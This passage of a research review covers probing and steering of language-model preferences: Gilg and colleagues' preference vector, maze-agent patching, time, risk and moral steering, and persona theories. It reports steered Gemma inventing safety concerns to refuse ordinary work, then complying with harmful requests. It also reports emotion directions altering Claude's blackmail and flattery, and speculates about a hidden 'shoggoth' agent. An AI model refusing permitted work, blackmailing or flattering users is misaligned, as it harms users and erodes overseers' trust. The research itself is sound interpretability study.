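A correlation of 0.867 means that the probe accounts for about three quarters of the variation in utilities. The figures fall only a little on new topics, so the probe can't simply be using a memorised list of liked and disliked subjects. However, the researchers pooled the predictions for all topics before computing the correlation, so a probe could score well by predicting roughly the right average utility for each new topic, much as Llama-2 places cities in the right country. Some topics are also closely related, so holding out harmful requests is a weaker test if requests about security and the law stay in the fitting data.

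As a further check, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the same utilities using a text encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector describing its content. Both models' own activations predicted the utilities better than the encoder did, and the gap was wider on new topics. Their encoder has 8 billion weights. The earlier report used one with only 22 million, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, and a commenter objected that the comparison was unfair.

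The larger encoder scored close to the base version of Gemma, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The base version had scored 0.63 on new topics, against 0.82 for the assistant version. So the content of a task predicts a good part of its utility, and training as an assistant adds something more. That could be information about the model's preferences, or a tendency to gather information about the task at the end of the user's message, where the researchers looked. The earlier report's author acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the two.

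In the earlier report, the probe correctly predicted Gemma's choice in 77% of pairs. The fitted utilities themselves would get only about 87% right, because no single ranking reproduces all of Gemma's choices. The software sampled pairs with similar utilities more often, and these are the hardest to predict. The probe scores each task separately, so its ranking can't contain cycles or depend on the order in which the tasks are presented. It can therefore show what a model tends to favour, but it can't explain why GPT-4o chose the car only when the car came first.

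Gilg and colleagues also applied the probe, which they had fitted only to tasks, to 500 true and 500 false statements. True statements scored higher on average in both models, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. This is weak evidence that the Assistant represents saying true things as favourable, because the text encoder's probe separated true from false about as well.

### When the preference changes

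Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how much each task's probe score changed and how much more or less often the model chose that task. For tasks about the subject in the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. A descriptive probe, by contrast, should give a cheese recipe much the same score whether or not the model has been told to like cheese.

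An instruction that praises cheese might raise the probe score of anything that mentions cheese, so the researchers also tested conflicting preferences. They told the model that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, without specifying which mattered more, then offered it a maths problem about cheese. Across 48 combinations of this kind, changes in probe score still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in choice.

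In the subtlest version, the model read a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied. One variant described a person fascinated by TED talks on AI, and another described someone who found them painfully dull. When the researchers compared the two variants, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that merely reacted to enthusiastic words would not be expected to single out one task.

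The instructions can change a model's whole preference ranking. In the earlier report, the utilities under simple instructions barely correlated with the default ones (0.11), but the probe fitted to the default Assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. Gilg and colleagues also found that, when Gemma played an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, while the text encoder's probe did not reverse its ranking.

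The encoder does respond to context, though. Its scores for true and false statements reversed when the model was instructed to lie. A change in scores after a change in instructions is therefore suggestive evidence, but intervening on the model gives stronger evidence.

### Steering the choice

In the steering experiment, Gemma again chose between two tasks. While it processed the prompt, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations at every token of one task (the steered task) and subtracted it at every token of the other. They set the strength as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream vector. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at a strength of −0.06 and about 99% of the time at +0.06. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The experiment covered 150 pairs in both orders, including pairs of one harmful and one harmless task.

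Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could make the model avoid it completely, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already rates most harmless tasks highly, so there is little room to raise their ratings.

The effect depends strongly on the layer. It was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and peaked at 23, whereas the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. This may explain why the earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, since its best probe came from layer 31. By the later layers the information is easy to read, but a change to it may come too late to alter the choice. (Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, gives a similar picture.)

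The figures of 1% and 99% are somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the maximum strength of 0.06 after looking at the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task that they had also used to select the layer. Neither problem could plausibly produce a swing this large if there were no real effect.

It's less clear whether the vector makes the favoured task more attractive or makes it stand out so that the model answers it by default. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude every explanation based on salience. Their experiments without a choice between tasks suggest that the vector does more than direct attention. It seems to affect the model's general willingness as well as how it ranks a particular task. When they subtracted the vector throughout a conversation, Gemma refused ordinary requests and invented safety concerns. When they added it at the same strength, the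 share of harmful requests that Gemma carried out rose from 0% to 65%, and it turned down some ordinary work as beneath it.

Steering with the probe did not work on Qwen. At the layer where the probe predicted best, its predictions correlated with utilities at 0.946, higher than on Gemma, but steering there moved the choice by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Steering at five other layers did no better. Raising the steering strength to as much as 2.0, forty times the original setting, moved the choice by 5 to 17 points, with no clear trend. This pilot used ten pairs, so it can't rule out a small effect, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

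Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Other researchers have found that adding a single direction has weaker effects in such models, and that methods that account for this routing can restore control. Whatever the cause, the Qwen result shows that a direction can predict preferences very well without giving an engineer a way to change them. Only Gemma passed all three tests.

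### One direction among several

Gilg and colleagues claim that at least one direction in Gemma has these properties. To look for others, they removed the preference vector from the recorded activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. Predictions hardly got worse for new tasks from familiar topics, but they collapsed for new topics after the first removal. Many directions therefore contain information about preferences, but most of it seems specific to particular topics.

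The direction also depends on the tasks. When the researchers left out one of the five task collections and refitted everything, the cosine between the old and new vectors ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.) At the lowest value, the vectors are about 45 degrees apart. That is close compared with random vectors of 5,376 numbers, which would be almost perpendicular, but the two directions are still clearly different.

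In the most important experiment for an engineer, the researchers deleted the part of Gemma's activations along the preference vector at every token while the model was choosing. Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they did this at layer 23, where steering works best. The model therefore doesn't need the vector to choose, even though adding it can override a choice.

Their preferred explanation is that the choice depends on many directions, so the others can make up for the loss of one. They also say that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. The second explanation fits the data poorly, because deleting random directions instead lowered agreement to between 75 and 96%. The experiment doesn't explain why deleting a random direction disturbs choices more than deleting the preference vector. Deleting the preference vector alone would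 probably not erase a preference.

### Valence, truth and emotion

Other researchers have found directions for good and bad without using choices between tasks. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Because they had balanced supported and opposed statements, this direction captured the model's stance. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along it correlated with the model's answer at 0.89.

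Steering along the same direction changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between words such as "apple" and "banana". This fits the method, because Lu and colleagues added the same vector at every token, which favours whichever option sounds better. Gilg and colleagues treated the two options differently, so they could favour either one.

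The direction also tracked factual judgements. When the model judged statements such as "a comes before b", their positions along it correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a direction that Lu and colleagues derived from those judgements alone. They call the result the Valence-Assent Axis, because it seems to combine what is good with what the model accepts as true. The correlation is weaker evidence of a link than the steering results, because the statements fall into two groups, right and wrong, and any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will give highly correlated positions, even if the vectors differ.

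These results also point to a risk in editing preferences. Lu and colleagues asked the model to reason before judging whether one word precedes another in the alphabet, and steered it towards the wrong answer. In one case it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". The argument is valid, but its premise is false, and the model would not normally make this mistake. Stronger steering produced more reasoning of this kind in all eight models they tested. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also separates true from false statements, so using it to change preferences might affect factual answers.

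Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Barenholtz describes their method, Claude wrote short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The direction for each emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over the others, with patterns common in neutral dialogue removed. These directions affected the model's behaviour, including how often it blackmailed someone or flattered the user. Blackmail is a choice, so the directions matter for preferences, but a change in how often the model blackmails doesn't show how an emotion would reorder a list of options.

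Barenholtz couldn't use the original stories, so he tested static word vectors on stories that another model had written from the same instructions. The vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41 to 51% of cases, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about desperation can be full of words that tend to appear near "desperate" without containing that word. Barenholtz says his comparison doesn't address the steering results.

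The meaning of a direction also depends on what researchers subtract to get it. Tagliabue and colleagues first computed a pain direction by subtracting the average of control sentences, some of which were about fear, and its cosine with fear was only 0.12. When they used neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. *The Value Axis* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to find a direction for whether a model is on the right track in its current task. Despite the name, this is different from how much the model favours an option.

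Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested more directly whether choices depend on an internal state or only on words. They steered models towards positive or negative states in different "zones" and later let them choose between the zones. The steering changed what the models wrote about each zone, and that text alone could have explained their choices. So the researchers produced all the text without steering, then steered the model only while it computed its cache, the stored results from earlier tokens that it reuses for later ones. The text was identical in every condition, but the later choices still shifted in proportion to the steering strength.

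This dependence was almost absent in a base model and appeared during direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In Gemma, however, a probe could already predict many of the assistant's preferences from the base model's activations. The two studies used different directions and methods, but together they suggest that a base model already contains much of the relevant information, and that training it as an assistant makes its choices depend on that information.

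### Searching without labels

All these methods start with a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions without being told what they should represent. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

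ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j,$$

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations accurately while using as few entries as possible. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. The list is usually much longer than $x$, which allows the autoencoder to separate properties that overlap in the original activations. For a request for help with bribery, the active features might include one for money and one for secrecy. People, or other language models, give the features names by looking at the texts that activate them most.

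An engineer could search these features for any that rise and fall with utility, then steer the model by increasing one of them. This would separate preference from topic if "this is a maths problem" and "this is a favoured task" were different features, but training doesn't guarantee that. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, and a preference could still be spread over dozens of them, each tied to a particular kind of task. A feature that correlates with utility would also have to pass the same tests as a probe, since it could equally be representing the topic.

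Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering its output towards them. On two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, asking for the concept in the prompt steered the output best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors.

AxBench doesn't measure consistent choice, and the large effect on Gemma-3-27B shows that one well-chosen direction can strongly change a model's behavior in a particular task. But any internal method should have to meet the standard the benchmark sets. The instruction "You adore cheese" also changed Gemma's choices, and writing it requires no access to the activations. The case for an internal method therefore depends on whether its effect lasts where an instruction's would fail, for example when a later message tells the model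 the opposite.

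## Can the parts of a network that cause a choice be found and adjusted?

A probe can find activations that rise and fall with a preference, but the network may not use those activations when it chooses. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choice changes too. A common method is activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two inputs that lead to different choices, then repeat one run with some activations copied from the other.

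### Copying activations between runs

Suppose a toy network chooses between $20 today and $30 later. Unit P responds to the amounts of money, and units Q and R both respond to the length of the wait. The network computes P − Q and chooses the $30 if the result is positive.

| Run | P | Q | R | P − Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 in a week | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| $30 in a year | 3 | 5 | 5 | −2 | Take $20 |
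| Year, with P from the week run | 3 | 5 | 5 | −2 | Take $20 |
| Year, with Q from the week run | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| Year, with R from the week run | 3 | 5 | 1 | −2 | Take $20 |

A linear probe could read the delay equally well from Q or R, but only copying Q changes the choice, because nothing later in the network uses R.

Patching can also miss parts of the network that affect the choice. The choice depends on P, but copying P has no effect because P is the same in both runs. If the network used the average of Q and R instead of Q alone, copying Q would produce a tie (3 − 3 = 0), and only copying both units would reverse the choice. A weak result may therefore mean that several parts of the network do the same job.

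### A maze-solver with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) patched a small image-processing network that moves an agent through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

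In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances together predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The agent's preference seems to shift with this irrelevant feature, but the evidence is weak, since leaving that distance out only lowers the accuracy to 81.7%.

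About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was. They copied the activations of these channels from one maze into another. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would have been close to zero if the channels affected the choice only through the cheese's location.

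A broader check, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, gave weaker results. Copying the 11 channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it stayed the same. Copying 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The cheese-tracking channels matter more than randomly chosen ones, but much of their average effect comes from something other than the cheese's location.

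The researchers could also redirect the agent by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to +5.5. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and computed

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} p_i\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of moves on the shortest path and $p_i$ is the probability of making the $i$-th move correctly. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are typical probabilities per move, not success rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would go straight to the target only about 2.6% of the time, although it could also get there by a detour.

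Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find. The edits may also have been less effective because a hand-set number only crudely imitates the activity that real cheese produces.

It's doubtful whether these edits changed a preference at all. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but hiding the cheese from the network often had the same effect. The edit may therefore have kept the agent from detecting the cheese without changing its preference for it. To change that preference, an edit would have to alter how the agent weighs the cheese against the corner while it still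 detects both. A second vector, which made the agent more likely to go to the corner, may come closer to this.

### Money now or money later

Researchers working with language models have followed a longer sequence, in which they locate the parts that affect a choice, work out what those parts encode, and then steer them. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, did this for preferences about time in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The model answers without a separate reasoning stage, so matching words stay at matching positions in different prompts, which makes patching easier.

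They treat the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay,

$$V = \lambda(t)\cdot r.$$

If the weight is 0.9 for six months and 0.3 for ten years, $20,000 in six months is worth $18,000 and $100,000 in ten years is worth $30,000, so the model should choose the $100,000.

To locate the preference, the researchers fitted linear probes, patched activations between prompts that differed in their stated time horizon, and ran gradient-based attribution on two kinds of prompt. Attribution estimates the effects of many patches at once from how sensitive the output is to each component, which takes much less computation than carrying out each patch.

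All four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, the entire upper half of the model's 36 layers (numbered from 0). The evidence for particular components is more informative. Patching had the largest effect at the attention part of layer 24, which moves information between tokens. This component also stood out in both attribution runs. The feed-forward parts of layers 35 and 31, which process each token separately, ranked next, followed by the attention part of layer 21. The region also carries information about things other than time. In layers 19 to 31, a probe could detect with over 95% accuracy whether a chain of reasoning had been reliable so far.

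The researchers found that the activations for time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters along a curve. The activations for short-term and long-term choices overlap heavily at the end of the user's message but are clearly separate a few tokens later, where the model's reply begins. The researchers infer that this is where the model turns a time horizon into a choice between two options.

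They then steered the model with a vector derived from a probe. The best result came at layer 22 with a strength of 50, where the score for the long-term completion over the short-term one rose from 0.17 to 1.39. This is a rise of 1.22 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the long-term completion by $e^{1.22}$, or about 3.4. If the scores are ordinary log-odds, the probability rose from about 54% to 80%. Reversing the vector shifted the model towards the short term. Output quality fell at a strength of 60, so the best setting was close to the highest usable strength.

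Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, but the probe was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%). Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their evidence for steering as suggestive.

Their behavioural tests show why someone might want to steer this model. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When they set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the unsteered model chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options in the prompt rather than simple uncertainty, and the size of the larger sum had almost no effect. Without a deadline, it preferred the same option whichever came first. Several leading commercial models avoided the option that would arrive too late 95–100% of the time.

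The main results show only that steering shifts the balance between long-term and short-term completions, which would probably not be enough to repair this failure. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the long-term option are +3 in one order and −3 in the other, so the model picks it 95% or 5% of the time. Steering that adds 1.22 to both would raise these to about 99% and 14%. The average would rise from 50% to about 56%, but position would still decide the answer. Steering towards the short term could reduce the errors with these deadlines, but it would also push the model away from the larger sum even when there was plenty of time to receive it. To fix the problem, an engineer would have to strengthen the effect of the deadline or weaken the effect of position.

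The model's patience also depends on whether it reasons step by step. Such reasoning made it less patient, but made a related model with 8 billion weights more patient. A steering strength chosen for answers with step-by-step reasoning may therefore be wrong for answers without it, and vice versa.

### Risk and moral reasoning

A steering vector can also come directly from a model's choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), Google's Gemma-2-9B chose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. The gamble it picked stayed for the next round, and a new random gamble replaced the other. The researchers repeated this 3,000 times in random order, without showing the model its earlier choices.

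This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from an unknown distribution. It assumes that each gamble $z$ has a weight $\pi(z)$, and that a new gamble $z'$ replaces the current one with probability

$$\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z)+\pi(z')}.$$

If one gamble has twice the weight of the other, it should be chosen two thirds of the time. Over many rounds, each gamble appears in proportion to its weight, which gives a map of what the model favours. The formula is again the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a single ranking, so the map would not show any cycles in the choices.

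Zhu and colleagues then fitted a linear probe that predicted a gamble's place on this map from the model's activations, and used the probe's weights as a steering vector. For comparison, they derived a second vector from the model's stated willingness to pay for the gambles, and a third from the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety".

The researchers tested the vectors on four choices. One was between an 80% chance of winning $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and another used the same amounts as losses. Adding either of the two vectors based on the model's behaviour made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting either made it less willing. The vector based on words had little effect. However, the researchers used the same four choices to select the best layer for each vector, so the results probably overstate how well the vectors would work on new gambles.

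The vectors also changed how risky the model rated 150 real-life activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the vectors based on behaviour consistently did better than the one based on words. But in their ratings, the vector based on words did better than the one based on prices when they steered towards caution. It's also unclear whether the main vector isolates an attitude to risk, because the map records how much the model favours each gamble, which presumably depends on the likely winnings as well as the uncertainty.

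In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to steer models' reasoning about moral dilemmas toward either utilitarianism or deontology. Utilitarianism judges actions by their overall consequences, while deontology judges them by duties and rules. They used three older open models: Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

The researchers looked for layers where the same attention heads (units within a layer's attention part) helped predict both utilitarian and deontological judgements, but where the two theories were associated with different feed-forward units. At these branch points, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units associated with only the unwanted theory. They then gave the models 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and measured which theory's name the model was more likely to write after "From a". The table shows the average probability of the utilitarian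 label relative to the deontological one.

| Model | No steering | Towards utilitarianism | Towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six changes go in the intended direction. Vicuna became less utilitarian when the researchers pushed it towards utilitarianism.

For finer control, they found a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$ at each branch point. A user can then set weights such as 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological. The method makes the smallest change to the residual stream $h$ that satisfies

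$$(d-u)\cdot h' = \log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U},$$

where $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ are the two weights and $h'$ is the residual stream after the change. For an 80/20 split, the right-hand side is about −1.39. If one prompt gives a value of 0.5, the method lowers it by 1.89. If another gives −1, it lowers it by only 0.39. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

This difference matters for consistency because setting a value removes all variation along that one direction, including variation caused by wording or position, while adding a fixed amount leaves the variation in place. But setting a value also removes variation that should be there, such as a greater concern for duty when someone has made a promise.

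On Llama, the average probability missed the target by a mean of about 2 points across the 11 settings, and by less than 5 points in each. Stating the weights in the prompt instead gave a mean error of about 15 points. Errors were larger on the other models, reaching 14 points on Vicuna and 20 on Yi. Vicuna also needed the blocking step first, because without it the fine control couldn't reliably separate mostly utilitarian settings from mostly deontological ones.

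### Why a good predictor can steer badly

In the toy example, R predicted the choice perfectly but had no effect on it. A direction that does affect a choice may still predict that choice better than it controls it.

Suppose one activation equals a preference signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. But if later layers use only the first activation, changing the second has no effect. A steering vector of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the first activation by only 0.71. A vector of the same length along the difference between the average activations for the two preferences moves it by 1, because the second activation has the same average in both cases.

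Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for variation within groups, as the probe in the example does, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves just the mean difference.

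The experiments used three models with 8 to 12 billion weights and two properties, truthfulness and positive sentiment. For fairness, the vectors' effects were compared at the same level of disturbance to the models' predictions on unrelated sentences.

In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. A second analysis at other layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. The best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference for truthfulness, but it steered about as well for sentiment.

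Neither property is a preference between options, so the size of the gap for preferences is unknown. But the ridge probes in earlier studies correct for noise in a similar way, which could be one reason Gilg and colleagues' accurate probe failed to steer Qwen-3.5-122B. The same kind of probe steered Gemma-3-27B very well, so the gap can't always be large. Comparing a probe with the mean difference takes little work, and an engineer should do it before concluding that a preference can't be steered.

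How well steering works also depends on the layer. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, as on Gemma-3-27B, steering worked best several layers before the layer where probing worked best. For choices between gambles, however, Zhu and colleagues' vectors worked best at layers 39 to 41, the last three of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. A vector that close to the output may act directly on the scores for the possible answers.

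### A new judgement or a favoured label?

If a model answers with a letter or a fixed word, a steering vector can change the answer simply by making that letter or word more likely. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report a clear case of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta.

The model had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It correctly judged that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it also judged that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob", and it detected none of 4,957 contradictions.

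The researchers subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers and added the resulting vector near the end of the network. When they applied it only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", the model got every one right, which would look like a complete repair on a standard test.

They then applied the same vector to question types the model had already mastered. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions, so the vector hadn't taught it to tell the two apart. On other reasoning tests, directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" had the same effect as the vector. This outcome was likely from the start. The model almost never got a contradiction right without using that word, so the researchers couldn't separate correct reasoning from the label when they built the vector.

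The same problem could affect experiments on preferences. In the example prompt Zhu and colleagues published for their choice test, the risky gamble is option A. If it was always option A, a vector that merely favoured the letter A would appear to make the model more willing to take risks. Their ratings of real-life activities use numbers instead of letters, but the best vectors for those ratings came from much earlier layers, so they don't rule out a bias toward the letter A in the choice test. Gilg and colleagues largely avoided this by attaching the vector to the text of one task and testing both orders.

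The moral reasoning study is especially open to doubt because its main score is the probability of a label. Yuan and colleagues also used the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology" to select the feed-forward units, so the intervention and the measurement aren't independent. When people checked 100 outputs from each of two models, the justification matched the named theory in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna. But the main score doesn't record the verdict, so it can't show whether a steered model condemns the same person as before and only gives different reasons.

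Yuan and Vlachos' test is easy to adapt to preferences. Researchers could apply a vector for long-term rewards to questions that use the same answer letters but have nothing to do with time, such as which of two cities is larger. If the answers shift towards one letter, the vector is acting on the letter. They could also swap the letters in the original questions and check that the vector still favours the long-term option.

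### When steering has little effect

In several of these experiments, some interventions did less than expected. In the maze network, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the vector for the corner worked, but subtracting it didn't.

Steering also changes some answers much more easily than others. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know the answers to factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if the model repeated it in at least four. Steering made the models decline to answer 44, 30 and 18 percentage points more often on questions with uncertain answers, but only 5, 4 and 2 points more often on those with confident answers. Even a random vector raised the rate for uncertain answers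 by 7, 9 and 1 points.

If preferences behave in the same way, steering will mostly change choices that were nearly tied. The average shift could then look large even if the model's firmest preferences hardly moved. Researchers could check this by reporting the effect of steering separately for close and one-sided choices.

These results have simpler explanations than networks resisting steering. If several circuits serve the same goal, the others can still produce the behaviour after one is edited. Gilg and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why deleting the preference vector barely changed Gemma-3-27B's choices. In other cases, the behaviour may already be near its limit. Vicuna's move in the wrong direction is harder to explain, though Yuan and colleagues link it to a weaker separation between the two theories in that model's activations.

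None of this shows active compensation, in which later layers counteract a change to the activations. To detect it, researchers would have to record what each later layer adds to the residual stream, with and without steering, and check whether steering shifts those additions in the direction opposite to the vector. If later layers do compensate, a small test of a vector at one layer could mislead researchers about its effect on the final choice.

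### Order effects and cycles after steering

The studies of time, risk and moral reasoning report how far steering moves the average answer. Their main results don't include a count of cycles among the steered choices or show whether steering reduces the effect of the options' order. With their strongest steering, Gilg and colleagues got nearly the same choices in both orders, but they had decided in advance which task to favour in each pair.

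Simple arithmetic suggests what steering would do to a cycle. Suppose each option has a fixed amount of some property, such as delay, and steering adds to the log-odds of a choice in proportion to the difference:

$$\ell'(x,y)=\ell(x,y)+\alpha\,(t_x-t_y).$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ before steering, and $t_x$ is the amount of the property in $x$. Around a cycle of three options, the terms added by steering cancel, because $(t_A-t_B)+(t_B-t_C)+(t_C-t_A)=0$. Steering of any strength therefore leaves the sum of the log-odds around the cycle unchanged.

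Let A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 units of the property, and let each option beat the next with log-odds of 1. With $\alpha=1$, the choices change as follows:

| Choice | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 88% |
| B over C | 73% | 88% |
| C over A | 73% | 27% |

The majority choices no longer form a cycle, since A now beats both B and C. But A beats C only 73% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 88%. Doubling the steering strength would remove this violation too, because the steering vector would then outweigh the model's original pattern of choice. If the three options had the same amount of the property, steering would make no difference at any strength.

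Strong steering can therefore impose a ranking on options, but only if they differ along the chosen direction and the model's output stays coherent at the strength required.

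## Does a model have one set of preferences or one for each role it plays?

Most of the choices in the earlier experiments came from a language model's default character, the helpful Assistant. A user can change that character with a sentence, such as a request to act as a ruthless negotiator, and the same weights will then produce different choices. An engineer who has adjusted the Assistant's choices can't assume that the negotiator's choices have changed too. Whether they have depends on what the characters have in common inside the network.

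### Masks and simulations

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model that learns to continue stories and speeches has to represent the goals and habits of whoever is speaking. Later training turns it into a chatbot by selecting and refining one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, much as a reader can ask what Hamlet wants. Whether the network has any goals beyond those of its characters is a separate question, to which the paper offers several possible answers.

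One view compares the network to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and can override the Assistant. A view at the other extreme compares the network to an operating system running a simulation, where only the simulated characters have goals. A third view adds a simple router that selects which character to play. If a developer trained a chatbot to keep users talking, the router might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters aimed to keep users talking.

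An edit should have different effects under these views. If one agent sits behind every role, changing that agent's preferences should change the choices in every role, but changing only the character it plays might not last. If the preferences belong to the characters, each character might have its own, which an engineer would have to edit separately. The characters might also share machinery, such as a way of marking options as attractive, and differ only in which options they mark. Strengthening all the marks would then make each character pursue its own aims harder.

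One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When Claude continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favoured the side with the more attractive task across 50 versions of the prompt, half with the sides swapped. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

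This could be because a shoggoth wants the dice problem, or because a habit spread from the Assistant's training into the model's predictions in general. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter, and some of those observations count against a shoggoth. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it produced technical data for a programming notebook, as a base model might. An agent with strong goals of its own would presumably leave more trace of them in such text.

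### One probe, seven characters

Gilg and colleagues looked directly for machinery that the roles share. Besides the Assistant, they had Gemma-3-27B play six characters chosen for their varied preferences: Aura (an AI that believes it has an inner life), a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and an "evil" man who enjoys cruelty. A paragraph before each task described the character. They measured each character's utilities for the same 6,000 tasks.

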